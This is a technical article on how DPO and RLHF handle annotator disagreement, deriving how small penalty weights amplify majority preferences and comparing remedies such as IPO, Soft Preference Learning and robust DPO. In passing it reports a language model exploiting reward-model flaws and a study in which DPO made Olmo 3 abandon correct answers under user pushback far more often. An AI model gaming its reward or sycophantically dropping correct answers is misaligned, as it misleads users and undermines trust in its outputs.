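# Limits of direct preference optimisation when annotators disagree

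## Training on preference pairs, with and without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on people's choices between answers. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers, then marks the better one. The two answers and the mark make up a preference pair. Using a large collection of these pairs, DPO adjusts the model so that the preferred answers become more likely relative to the rejected ones. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses the same pairs but first trains a separate reward model to score answers.

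Both methods assume that one set of scores describes what all the annotators want. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) calls this the preference homogeneity assumption. It does little harm when annotators are judging which of two programs runs. But on immigration, abortion, or even the right length for a summary, competent annotators will prefer opposite answers in the same pair because they want different things. Neither method can record that such a pair is contested.

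### Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF

A pretrained language model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to raise the probability of each answer. Given enough examples, the model reproduces their frequencies, so if 30% of the example answers to a question take one view, about 30% of the model's answers will too. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that good examples are expensive to write, and that for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is often no single correct answer to copy. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

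RLHF uses those comparisons in two stages. In the first, developers train an explicit reward model, typically a language model whose output layer they have replaced with one that produces a single number, the score r. To get from marks to scores they need an assumption about how people choose, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

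If two responses have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Only the gaps matter, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

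The second stage is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards the answers that score well. The classic algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimisation). A common newer one, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), scores several answers to a prompt against each other. Left unchecked, the language model drifts into text that exploits flaws in the reward model, so developers subtract a penalty for leaving the reference model, which is the model as it stood before preference training. Write π(y) for the probability the trained model gives to answer y, and ρ(y) for the probability the reference model gives it. For each prompt, the aim is to

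maximise: average of r(y) over the model's answers − β · KL(π ‖ ρ)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/ρ(y)) over the trained model's own answers. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. The smaller the penalty weight β, the further the trained model can move from ρ. Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range as 0.01 to 0.1.

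### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO starts from the same penalised objective and gets rid of the reward by algebra. For any scores r, the objective has a known best solution. Call it q:

q(y) = ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The best model, q, multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's score, then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to one: q(y) = ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Z is the sum of ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers. Written in terms of q, the objective is β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ q). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest at π = q.

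This formula is of little direct use, because nobody can sum over every possible answer to a prompt. But it can be turned round. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

r(y) = β log(q(y)/ρ(y)) + β log Z

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the gap between two scores for the same prompt, and β log Z is the same in both, so it cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( β log(q(A)/ρ(A)) − β log(q(B)/ρ(B)) )

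The right-hand side contains no reward model and no Z. It contains only probabilities that the two language models can compute. Rafailov and colleagues put the model in training, π, in the place of q and minimised the average over all pairs of

−log σ( β log(π(preferred)/ρ(preferred)) − β log(π(rejected)/ρ(rejected)) )

That is the DPO loss. The quantity β log(π(y)/ρ(y)) replaces the earlier score and is the implicit reward of the answer. DPO doesn't sample during training or fit a second network.

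Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 2% and the rejected one 4%, and training moves both to 3%. The odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one have doubled. With β at 0.1, however, the gap in implicit reward is 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07, which implies only a 52% chance that a person favours the preferred answer. The model must move a long way from the reference before the implied preference is clear. For the same reason, a small β can make a majority's share of the output far larger than its share of people.

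Let g be the gap in implicit reward between answers A and B. In the gradient of the loss, a mark for A pushes g up in proportion to 1 − σ(g), and a mark for B pushes it down in proportion to σ(g). If a share p of the annotators mark A, the pushes balance where p(1 − σ(g)) = (1 − p)σ(g), which gives σ(g) = p. So on a pair that many people have marked, training settles when the implied probability that A is preferred equals the share of annotators who marked A. The gradient is the same whether the others marked B because they misread the question or because they preferred B.

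### When DPO and RLHF reach the same model

In theory, the two methods produce the same model if there are unlimited comparisons covering all the answers, the language model and reward model are flexible enough to represent any probabilities and scores, and one set of scores explains everyone's marks. Scores that differ only by a constant for each prompt imply the same choices and have the same best model, so they can be treated as one family. Rafailov and colleagues proved that every such family contains exactly one member of the form β log(π(y)/ρ(y)), provided β is positive and the reference model gives every answer some probability. Searching over language models, as DPO does, is therefore equivalent to searching over scores. With unlimited data, both searches find the true scores and arrive at q.

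Real training meets none of these conditions fully. In the 2023 experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones in about 61% of GPT-4's comparisons, against 57% for PPO. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the figures were 36% and 26%. If both methods share an optimum, such gaps must come from how each method approaches it. A reward model generalises differently from a language model's own probabilities, and PPO samples new answers during training while DPO uses a fixed set of pairs. One set of small experiments is weak evidence about which method is better now.

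Disagreement breaks the third condition. Suppose half the annotators score answers A, B and C at 3, 0 and 0, and the other half score them at 0, 0 and −3. Shirali and colleagues would call each half an annotator type, meaning a group whose members share one set of scores. Across all annotators, A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a single set of scores that fits both figures implies that A beats C 88% of the time. The real figure is 95%, because both halves score A three points above C. The model therefore fails for the population even though it describes each annotator exactly.

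The two methods remain equivalent when annotators disagree, provided that neither model is restricted. A reward model fitted to the annotators' choices and a language model trained on them by DPO then minimise the same loss over the same family of scores, so they reach the same compromise. Shirali and colleagues show that this compromise ranks answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of being preferred to another drawn from the dataset, and note that their analysis of DPO carries over to RLHF. If a bad result follows from the compromise scores alone, switching from DPO to RLHF will not fix it. A failure peculiar to DPO must have another cause, such as the fixed set of pairs or the lack of a reward model that someone could inspect or alter before training the language model on it.

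### DPO in current models

DPO is still in use. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect what data a model trained on, describes modern recipes as typically combining SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. *Thomson* (2026) uses two DPO stages before reinforcement learning, because DPO gives the later stage a warm start at substantially lower cost. *Limite 1B* (2026) includes one pass of DPO over its pairs.

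The best-documented case is Olmo 3, a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI published along with their training data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, trained the Instruct models by SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. In the 32-billion-parameter version, the DPO stage raised the score on a mathematics benchmark from 74.4 to 86.6 and on a chat benchmark from 42.2 to 69.7, while a safety score fell from 92.1 to 88.9. Their β of 5 is not directly comparable with 0.1, because their loss divides each log ratio by the length of the answer. For an answer of 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), the effective weight is 0.01, at the bottom of the usual range.

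The pairs come from Dolci-Instruct-DPO, which covers 259,922 prompts. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) reports that about 125,000 of them involve no judge. A large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred answer, and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected answer. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected answers from the output of 23 open models. The remaining 10,000 are longer conversations.

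So no human annotators disagreed about these pairs, because none labelled them. The preferences came from one model's judgments or from a rule about model size, and the data doesn't record what people would have disputed about the answers. Training can still pass on the labelling model's preferences. Blank and colleagues measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 abandons a correct answer when a user objects, and found that DPO raised the rate from 12% to 32%, although the pairs contain no overt examples of this behaviour. When they trained on the Qwen pairs alone with the labels reversed, the rate was 0.6%. The wide use of DPO therefore shows that the method matters, but not that developers routinely train on contested human judgments, which can be found only in datasets that people labelled.

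### Labelling errors and real disagreement

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, distinguish annotation errors from human label variation. Errors have invalid causes, such as carelessness, misread instructions or a confusing interface, and better annotator training or clearer guidelines can reduce them. Variation comes from ambiguity in the task and from differences in what people value, and annotator training should not remove it. The distinction matters for DPO because errors and variation call for opposite treatment. A model that sides heavily with the majority filters out noise if the minority labels are mistakes, but it disregards real preferences if the minority meant what it marked.

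Slocum and colleagues report a 37% rate of cross-rater disagreement in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of dialogues that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants, and add that researchers attribute much of it to random noise. Random error, real differences in preference, or any mixture of the two could produce this rate, so the rate alone cannot establish how much of the disagreement is noise. If every pair has one right answer and each rater independently misses it 24.5% of the time, two raters will differ on 2 × 0.245 × 0.755 of the pairs, which is 37%. If raters never make mistakes but every pair splits the population 75.5 to 24.5 by preference, two people drawn at random will also differ on 37% of the pairs.

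The figure's origin makes it even harder to interpret. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers on roughly 320 examples. This doesn't measure how often crowdworkers disagree with one another. They suspected that the sample was poor, since their reward model also did several points worse on it than on the full test set. They had deliberately let workers use their own idea of "helpful", which invites real disagreement, and had picked workers for the quality of their writing instead of checking their labels, which lets errors through. They also dropped every comparison in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference, so the disputed examples are unlikely to be mostly ones the worker found too close to call.

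Agreement rates can depend on how annotators are selected and how similar the answers are. The labellers who supplied OpenAI's data in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. They had passed a screening test, which can raise agreement by removing careless people or people with different views. In the 2023 study of DPO, human judges agreed with each other 65% of the time when comparing DPO's summaries with those from PPO's best setting, and 87% of the time when comparing summaries from PPO's best setting with those from a much worse one.

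In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall verdict on each pair agreed 61.65% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00% and 66.53%. Some of the disagreement seems to have been about how to weigh help against harm, which is a difference in values. But two narrow questions may also be easier to answer without mistakes than one broad one, and about a third of the judgments still conflicted. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need several labels on each pair and some record of the annotators' reasons, but Xu and colleagues observe that the major public preference datasets carry a single annotator's label or a merged one.

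### Four aims for a contested question

Even when a disagreement is clearly real, it is not obvious what a model should do about it. Suppose 60 of a town's 100 residents want to close the main street to cars, 40 want to keep it open, and people ask a model what the town should do. At least four aims are possible for the model's answer.

One option is to follow the majority and argue for closing every time. This suits cases where the minority is mostly mistaken, but is hard to defend otherwise.

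Another aim is to maximise average satisfaction. This is the average value that all the people concerned place on the answer, so strength of feeling counts. Suppose the 60 value an answer on their side at 1, the 40 are shopkeepers who value one on theirs at 3, and everyone values the opposing answer at 0. Arguing for closing then averages 0.6 and arguing against it averages 1.2, so the minority's answer wins. Shirali and colleagues defend this aim on technical grounds. Different sets of scores can fit the same choices equally well, and they prove that, under weak assumptions, only a weighted sum of the types' scores picks out the same best model whichever set one uses. Weighting each person equally is the natural choice. The proof rules out some attractive rivals, such as making the worst-served group as satisfied as possible, but it does not solve the old problem of comparing one person's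 3 with another's 1.

A third possibility is proportional output, in which each view appears about as often as people hold it, so 60% of answers argue for closing and 40% against. Slocum and colleagues favour something close to this for questions like how best to reduce income inequality, because a model that nearly always gives the most popular answer may entrench it. Rafailov and colleagues had earlier objected that if half of all people believe a misconception, nobody wants a model that asserts it in half of its replies. This objection applies to matters of fact but not to questions of value. Proportional output also has a practical weakness, since someone who asks once gets only one side.

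The last aim is to write one answer that each side accepts as fair. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, calls this "maximum equal approval". It is measured by asking people on each side whether the answer fairly includes their perspective, given that it may also include others. The best answer has the highest level of approval that all sides reach at once. An answer that 70% of the closers and 70% of the shopkeepers accept would therefore beat one that 90% of the closers and 50% of the shopkeepers accept. Stray compares the idea to Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy and concedes that it will not always give an ideal result. Somebody must also decide what the sides are. DPO cannot train the model to write a balanced answer if both answers in every pair argue for one side, however the annotators mark them.

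A method can meet one of these aims and fail another. The model that always argues for closing the street follows the majority perfectly, but its average satisfaction is 0.6, half the maximum of 1.2, and it gives the shopkeepers no share of the output. A model that splits its answers 60 to 40 is exactly proportional. Its average satisfaction is higher, at 0.84, but still well below the maximum, and it may never give an answer that both sides consider fair.

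## One question with an 80–20 split

At the settings developers normally use, DPO produces answers in proportions far from those annotators prefer. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and 80% of a large group of annotators prefer A. The reference model is equally likely to give either, and β is 0.1. Slocum and colleagues proved a result that implies the best model under DPO's objective would answer A 99.9999% of the time.

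### From shares of people to shares of output

Let p be the share of annotators who prefer A. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to their marks makes the predicted chance of A equal to p:

σ(r(A) − r(B)) = p, and therefore exp(r(A) − r(B)) = p/(1 − p)

Substituting this into the formula for the best model, q, gives the odds of the two answers in its output:

q(A)/q(B) = ρ(A)/ρ(B) · (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

Training therefore raises the odds among annotators to the power 1/β. An 80–20 split has odds of 4 to 1, and with β at 0.1 these become 4^10, or 1,048,576 to 1. The table gives A's share of the output for other splits, always with a reference model that is equally likely to produce either response.

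| Annotators' split | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 55–45 | 55% | 60% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60–40 | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80–20 | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

When β is 1, the model's output is proportional to the annotators' split. When β is in the usual range of 0.01 to 0.1, even a narrow majority's answer can make up nearly all of the output. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme case, where the minority's answer almost disappears, preference collapse.

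The result extends to more than two answers if a single set of scores fits everyone's choices. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and the other three options get 20%, 15% and 10%. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that gives each option equal probability, the trained model would choose the minimum wage 99.996% of the time.

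Real models write whole texts, and thousands of different texts can argue for the same view. If all the texts for one view have the same score, the formula also applies to views, with ρ(A) as the total probability that the reference model gives to texts for A. In practice, scores also vary with length, tone and accuracy, so the formula predicts the direction of the effect better than it predicts exact frequencies. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier survey research in which language models often put over 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion. The formula predicts this pattern, but other parts of training could also produce it.

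### Why RLHF has the same optimum

With only two answers, disagreement does not make the Bradley–Terry model wrong. An RLHF reward model trained on the 80–20 pair scores A higher by log 4, or 1.39, which is the gap that implies an 80% preference. The reward model therefore still reflects the minority's preference, which is lost only in the reinforcement learning stage. Xiao and colleagues stress that the bias persists even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives the same penalty weight as the condition for DPO and RLHF to match, so switching from DPO to RLHF with one reward model does not fix the problem unless the penalty weight also changes.

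The value of β determines whether always giving the majority's answer yields a higher objective than matching the 80–20 split. Suppose B's score is 0, A's is 1.39, and the reference model chooses each answer half the time. A model that always answers A has an average score of 1.39 and a KL divergence of 0.69 from the reference. A model that answers A 80% of the time has an average score of 1.11 and a divergence of 0.19. With β at 1, the objective is 0.69 for the model that always answers A and 0.92 for the proportional one. With β at 0.1, it is 1.32 for the model that always answers A and 1.09 for the proportional one.

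With no KL penalty, the best model would always give the higher-scored answer, even on a 51–49 split. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this pressure against diversity to the maximisation of expected reward. The KL penalty opposes the pressure but, on this account, is too weak to preserve the minority's share. Slocum and colleagues are therefore only half right to attribute the loss of diversity to the penalty.

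Raising β, however, also gives the reference model more weight. Suppose the reference model favours B by 9 to 1 while people favour A by 4 to 1. With β at 1, the trained model's odds of A are 4/9, so it gives the majority's answer only 31% of the time. Its output would match the split among people only if the reference model gave both answers equal probability, which no real language model does. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, the reference model usually gave one of the two almost all of the probability. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since the probability of a text shrinks with every added token.

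### Soft Preference Learning

The KL divergence is the difference between two quantities. One is the entropy of the trained model, H(π), which is the average of −log π(y) over its answers and is high when the model spreads its probability widely. The other is the cross-entropy, H(π, ρ), the average of −log ρ(y) over the same answers, which is high when the model writes things that are improbable under the reference model. The ordinary penalty gives both the same weight. Soft Preference Learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives entropy a weight of its own, α:

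maximise: average of r(y) + α · H(π) − β · H(π, ρ)

The best model now has

q(A)/q(B) = (ρ(A)/ρ(B))^(β/α) · (p/(1 − p))^(1/α)

Setting α equal to β gives back DPO. Setting α at 1 and leaving β at 0.1 keeps the annotators' odds as they are and greatly weakens the reference model's. In the example where the reference favours B by 9 to 1, A's share becomes 76%, close to the 80% of people who prefer it. The method needs no reward model either. Its loss on a pair is

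−log σ( α log(π(preferred)/π(rejected)) − β log(ρ(preferred)/ρ(rejected)) )

which differs from the DPO loss in one coefficient.

The ratio α/β works like a temperature, and Slocum and colleagues call it the global temperature. Ordinary temperature scaling flattens the distribution over each next token, so the model has many chances to pick a bad token in a long answer. Soft Preference Learning instead flattens the distribution over whole answers and, in theory, leaves their order unchanged.

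In their main test, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF for 5,000 steps with β at 0.1, using global temperatures from 1 to 11. They compared these models with DPO at higher token temperatures, sampling 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. Pairing each of three diversity measures with each of three quality measures gave nine comparisons. Soft Preference Learning had a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature scaling in all nine, and a better trade-off than DPO with any sampling method they tried in six. Its quality fell at high global temperatures, but its output never became mostly nonsense, whereas DPO's did at high enough token temperatures.

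The effect on problem-solving was mixed. On the hardest grade-school maths problems, a model trained at a global temperature of 1.1 found a correct answer within 128 attempts 58% of the time, compared with 49% for DPO and 54% for DPO with a token temperature of 1.1. On easy problems, its success rate on a single attempt was 24%, compared with 34% for DPO. With min-p sampling, which removes very improbable tokens, DPO did best on the hard grade-school problems, but Soft Preference Learning still led on a harder set.

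Slocum and colleagues also tested calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) on the multiple-choice benchmarks TruthfulQA and MMLU. DPO left the model worse calibrated than the SFT model it started from. Raising the global temperature soon made it better calibrated than the SFT model, at about the same accuracy as DPO. But a model can be right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident without reflecting an 80–20 split of opinion.

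The experiments came closest to contested questions with 60 statements from the Political Compass test. The models wrote 32 responses to each statement, and their political stances varied more at a global temperature of 2 than under DPO. This is evidence of a wider range of opinion, but the test had no population to compare it with. By the formula, with β at 0.1, a global temperature of 2 still turns an 80–20 split into 99.9% for the majority. Proportional output would require a global temperature of 10.

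Slocum and colleagues do not recommend full proportionality. The models performed best somewhere between that and DPO, and they suggest that label noise may explain the drop in quality at large α. Favouring the majority filters out random errors, but the 37% disagreement rate they cite for HH-RLHF could equally come from real differences in preference.

### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues reached a similar remedy by looking for the penalty that would make the output match the reward model's preferences exactly. They wrote the objective as the average of r(y) + R(π(y)), with R unknown, and required the best model to give each answer a probability proportional to exp(r(y)). The resulting differential equation has only one solution, R = −log π(y), apart from terms that do not affect the optimum. The average of −log π(y) is the entropy, so their objective is Soft Preference Learning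 with α = 1 and β = 0. They also show that replacing the KL divergence with another measure of distance from the reference model does not remove the bias, because the reference model's own biases remain.

Dropping the reference model altogether degraded the models' output. Most possible strings of tokens are gibberish, and a reward model trained on readable answers may score them unreliably. With the pure entropy term, the small model OPT-1.3B reached a perplexity of 2,344, against about 7 under standard RLHF. (Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step.) One sample output from Llama-2-7B just repeats the word "thank". Xiao and colleagues therefore use a conditional version, which applies the entropy term only to answers whose probability under the reference model is above a threshold and keeps the usual penalty for the rest.

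They trained this version with PPO and measured how far each language model's odds between two sampled answers were from the reward model's. For Llama-2-7B with β at 1, the divergence fell from 2.23 under standard RLHF to 1.57, where 0 would be a perfect match. The remaining gap is large, equal to that of a model that is certain of an answer to which the reward model gives a 21% chance. The output did not become more varied, as its entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, and the average answer grew from 108 to 254 tokens. This version was also trained to match the reward model's preferences, which are only as representative as the labels behind them.

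Both methods have another limit when there are more than two answers. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) shows that pairwise comparisons do not generally reveal what share of people put each answer first. Suppose annotators split 50–50 on every pair drawn from A, B and C. All six possible rankings could be equally common, so that each answer is the favourite of a third of the annotators. Or half could rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, so that B is nobody's favourite. The pairwise results are the same in both cases, so no method that uses only those results can give B the right share in both.

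### When amplification helps

If the question has a correct answer and the minority got it wrong, a developer should want to turn 80% into 99.9999%. Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, split the penalty in the same way but set the entropy weight slightly below the reference weight, which sharpens the output further than DPO does. With the entropy weight at 0.9 times the reference weight, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on grade-school maths rose from 26.4% to 28.8%, and its score for following instructions rose from 59.6% to 60.9%. These gains are small, and the maths scores varied by about two points between training runs. In coding, where a problem can have many valid solutions, an entropy weight of 1.1 times the reference weight worked better once the model had more than 100 attempts.

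So the best α depends on the question, but a training run normally uses one value for every question. Xiao and colleagues say they need matching only on prompts where the answer is a matter of opinion. Somebody would have to identify those prompts, but a dataset with one label per pair does not show which they are.

A real model may also never reach the optimum, and its answers could end up either more or less varied than the optimum implies. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers models that cannot represent the ideal distribution and are trained on rewards of 0 or 1. As β shrinks, any advantage in average reward eventually outweighs closeness to the reference model, so training tends towards a narrow set of high-reward answers even where the ideal distribution is broad. This prediction is qualitative, but it suggests that limited models can collapse further than their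 objective requires.

Stopping training early has the opposite effect. For the 80–20 pair with β at 0.1, DPO settles when the gap in implicit reward reaches 1.39. At half that gap, the model already gives answer A 99.9% of the time. It matches the annotators' 80% when the gap is only 0.14, a tenth of its final size. If each pair's gap moved independently under the DPO gradient, the model would by then give the majority's answer to a 60–40 pair about 61% of the time, which is also close to proportional. But where every annotator agreed, it would give their preferred answer only 91% of the time, so about one reply in eleven would still be an answer that nobody preferred. Xiao and colleagues accept that early stopping reduces the bias but point out that it cannot remove it, because the target of training is itself biased.

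## Contested pairs labelled by one person

The calculation for the 80–20 question assumed that the training data records how people split, but most preference datasets hold only one label for each pair. If 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, a single annotator drawn at random has a 40% chance of choosing B, the minority's answer. Whichever answer the annotator chooses, the pair will look the same as one on which everyone agrees.

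Let h be the log-ratio gap, log(π(A)/ρ(A)) − log(π(B)/ρ(B)), so that the gap in implicit reward is βh. If the data contains both labels in a ratio of 60 to 40, the average DPO loss on the pair is

−0.6 · log σ(βh) − 0.4 · log σ(−βh)

When the labels split 60 to 40 in favour of A, the loss is lowest where σ(βh) = 0.6, which means βh = log 1.5 = 0.405. With β at 0.1, the gap h is then 4.05. If the data contains a single label, for A, the loss is −log σ(βh). With β still at 0.1, this is 0.51 at a gap of 4.05, 0.007 at a gap of 50 and 0.00005 at a gap of 100. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimises it. Raising β makes the loss flatten out at a smaller gap but doesn't create a minimum.

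### Reward models that underfit

An explicit reward model has the same problem in theory, because its loss on a single label also keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows. But *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) argues that RLHF is more robust in practice. Its example is a pair on which 80% of people prefer A to B, but the few labels collected all favour A. (With three labels, this happens 51% of the time.) The best model under DPO then never answers B, whatever the weight of the KL penalty. Reward models tend to underfit such data, partly because developers regularise them, so the score gap stays finite. Reinforcement learning can then weigh this finite gap against the KL penalty, which keeps the language model closer to the reference. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, so it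 lacks this restraint.

At the usual β, the restraint from an underfitted reward model does little to protect a minority's preference. Even if the reward model scores A only one point above B, and the reference model is equally likely to give either, a β of 0.1 makes the odds of A over B e^10, or about 22,000 to 1. The argument is also an observation about practice, not a theorem, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained no RLHF models to test it. They acknowledge that stopping early can restrain DPO too.

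### IPO and its finite target

Their own remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the score with a win rate. Let w(y) be the chance that a person prefers y to another answer drawn from the dataset. IPO aims to

maximise: average of w(y) over the model's answers − β · KL(π ‖ ρ)

A score can be infinite, but a win rate cannot exceed 1. With w in place of r, the best model's log-ratio gap is (w(A) − w(B))/β. Suppose the dataset contains A and B equally often and a share p of people prefer A. Half the time the comparison is with an identical answer, which counts as an even chance, so w(A) = 1/4 + p/2 and w(B) = 1/4 + (1 − p)/2. The gap is therefore

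h = (2p − 1) / (2β)

IPO training needs neither win rates nor reinforcement learning. It minimises (h − 1/(2β))² on a pair marked for A and (h + 1/(2β))² on a pair marked for B. When both labels are present, the loss is lowest when h is the average of the two targets, 1/(2β) and −1/(2β), weighted by p and 1 − p, which gives the same formula.

The table compares the two methods with β at 0.1 and a reference model that is equally likely to give either answer.

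| Labels on the pair | DPO's gap | A's share under DPO | IPO's gap | A's share under IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for A, 40% for B | 4.05 | 98% | 1 | 73% |
| 80% for A, 20% for B | 13.9 | 99.9999% | 3 | 95% |
| One label, for A | no limit | approaches 100% | 5 | 99.3% |

IPO does not treat the minority's labels as errors, and it can even come close to proportional output, but only if the data contains both labels. With β at 0.25, a 60–40 split gives A 60% of the output and an 80–20 split gives it 77%. If one person labels the pair and picks A, A gets 88% of the output at the same β, whether the population splits 60–40 or 99–1. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises uniform targets more generally, because they amplify the training signal on close pairs and dampen it on clear ones.

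Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' evidence comes from toy problems with three or four possible answers and no text. In one, they labelled each pair among three answers once, and the labels formed a consistent ranking. DPO learned to always give the top answer at every penalty weight they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference model when the penalty was strong.

### When preferred answers become rarer

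A finite gap does not determine the probability of either answer. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO, like DPO, controls the ratio between two answers but not how far each one moves from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 2% and the rejected one 4%. If training divides the first probability by 100 and the second by a million, h rises to 9.2 and the DPO loss falls, even though the preferred answer's probability has dropped to 0.02%.

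In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) assumed that no answer appears in more than one pair and that the model has a separate parameter for each answer. They proved that the DPO loss then reaches its lowest value whenever the rejected answers have zero probability and the preferred ones have any at all. Some models that reach this minimum give almost no probability to any preferred answer and nearly all of it to text outside the training set. As with the single label, β affects the speed of training but not where it ends.

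They also showed that, in a simple model that ignores word order, DPO moves probability towards whichever word most distinguishes the preferred answer. If "the town should close the street" is preferred to "the town should open the street", training that model makes "close close close close close close" more likely relative to the preferred sentence. The effect is strongest when the two answers are similar, and it would happen even if everyone preferred the same answer.

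Their remedy, reward model distillation, brings back an explicit reward model without the reinforcement learning. Developers fit the reward model to the preference pairs, compute its scores for the answers once, and train the language model to minimise

(r(A) − r(B) − βh)²

Because the scores are finite, the gap is also finite. If the pairs cover every possible answer, distillation has the same optimal model as RLHF. It therefore restores the restraint that DPO loses, but it also amplifies majority preferences, as RLHF does.

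To test distillation, Fisch and colleagues had one reward model relabel a set of Reddit summaries, then selected 30,000 pairs, varying how often the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. When the longer summary won half the time or less, every distilled version beat DPO and IPO. The best version under those conditions matched the language model to whichever of five reward models fitted it most closely, and penalised it for moving away from the reference model. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with no planted bias, this version won 49.7% of direct comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9%. These experiments show that distillation handles a skewed sample better, but they provide little evidence about contested pairs, because a single reward model labelled all the summary pairs.

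*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) introduces PEPO, a remedy whose guarantee requires neither a reward model nor knowledge of how the pairs were sampled. The proof covers only the tabular setting, where each answer has its own entry and what is learned about one answer doesn't carry over to others.

### Conservative and robust DPO

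Another group of repairs leaves the basic method alone and changes how far it trusts each label. The oldest is conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023. It supposes that every label has a small probability ε of being wrong, and minimises

(1 − ε) · L(marked) + ε · L(reversed)

where L(marked) is the DPO loss on the label as given and L(reversed) is the loss with the label swapped. On a single label, this settles at an implied preference of 1 − ε. With ε and β both at 0.1, the gap stops at 22 instead of growing forever. But every pair has the same ε, so a disputed pair and an obvious one have the same target. If the data does contain a 60–40 split, conservative DPO with ε at 0.1 turns it into 58–42. It models dissent as random error, but it does not remove it.

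Robust DPO, which followed in 2024, does remove it. Instead of allowing for errors, it tries to subtract them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its loss as

[(1 − ε) · L(marked) − ε · L(reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

and suggests that values of ε from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation noise. If people flip labels at random at rate ε, this loss equals, on average, the DPO loss on clean labels. If the minority meant what it marked, the correction removes real preferences. When a share p of the labels favour A, the loss is lowest at an implied preference of (p − ε)/(1 − 2ε). With ε at 0.2, an 80–20 split becomes 100–0 and a 60–40 split becomes 67–33. On a pair with one label, robust DPO pushes the answers apart even harder than ordinary DPO, because the term it subtracts grows without limit.

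### Votes as targets

A fixed error rate is unnecessary if several people have judged each pair. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, use the votes themselves as the target. If a people mark A and b mark B, the target preference for A is

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

The constant c, set to 1, pulls the target towards an even split when there are few votes. Votes of 101 to 9 give a target of 0.91, and votes of 15 to 14 give 0.52. The DPO version, VDPO, weights the losses for A and B by the target, while the IPO version, VIPO, replaces p with the target in the formula for the gap.

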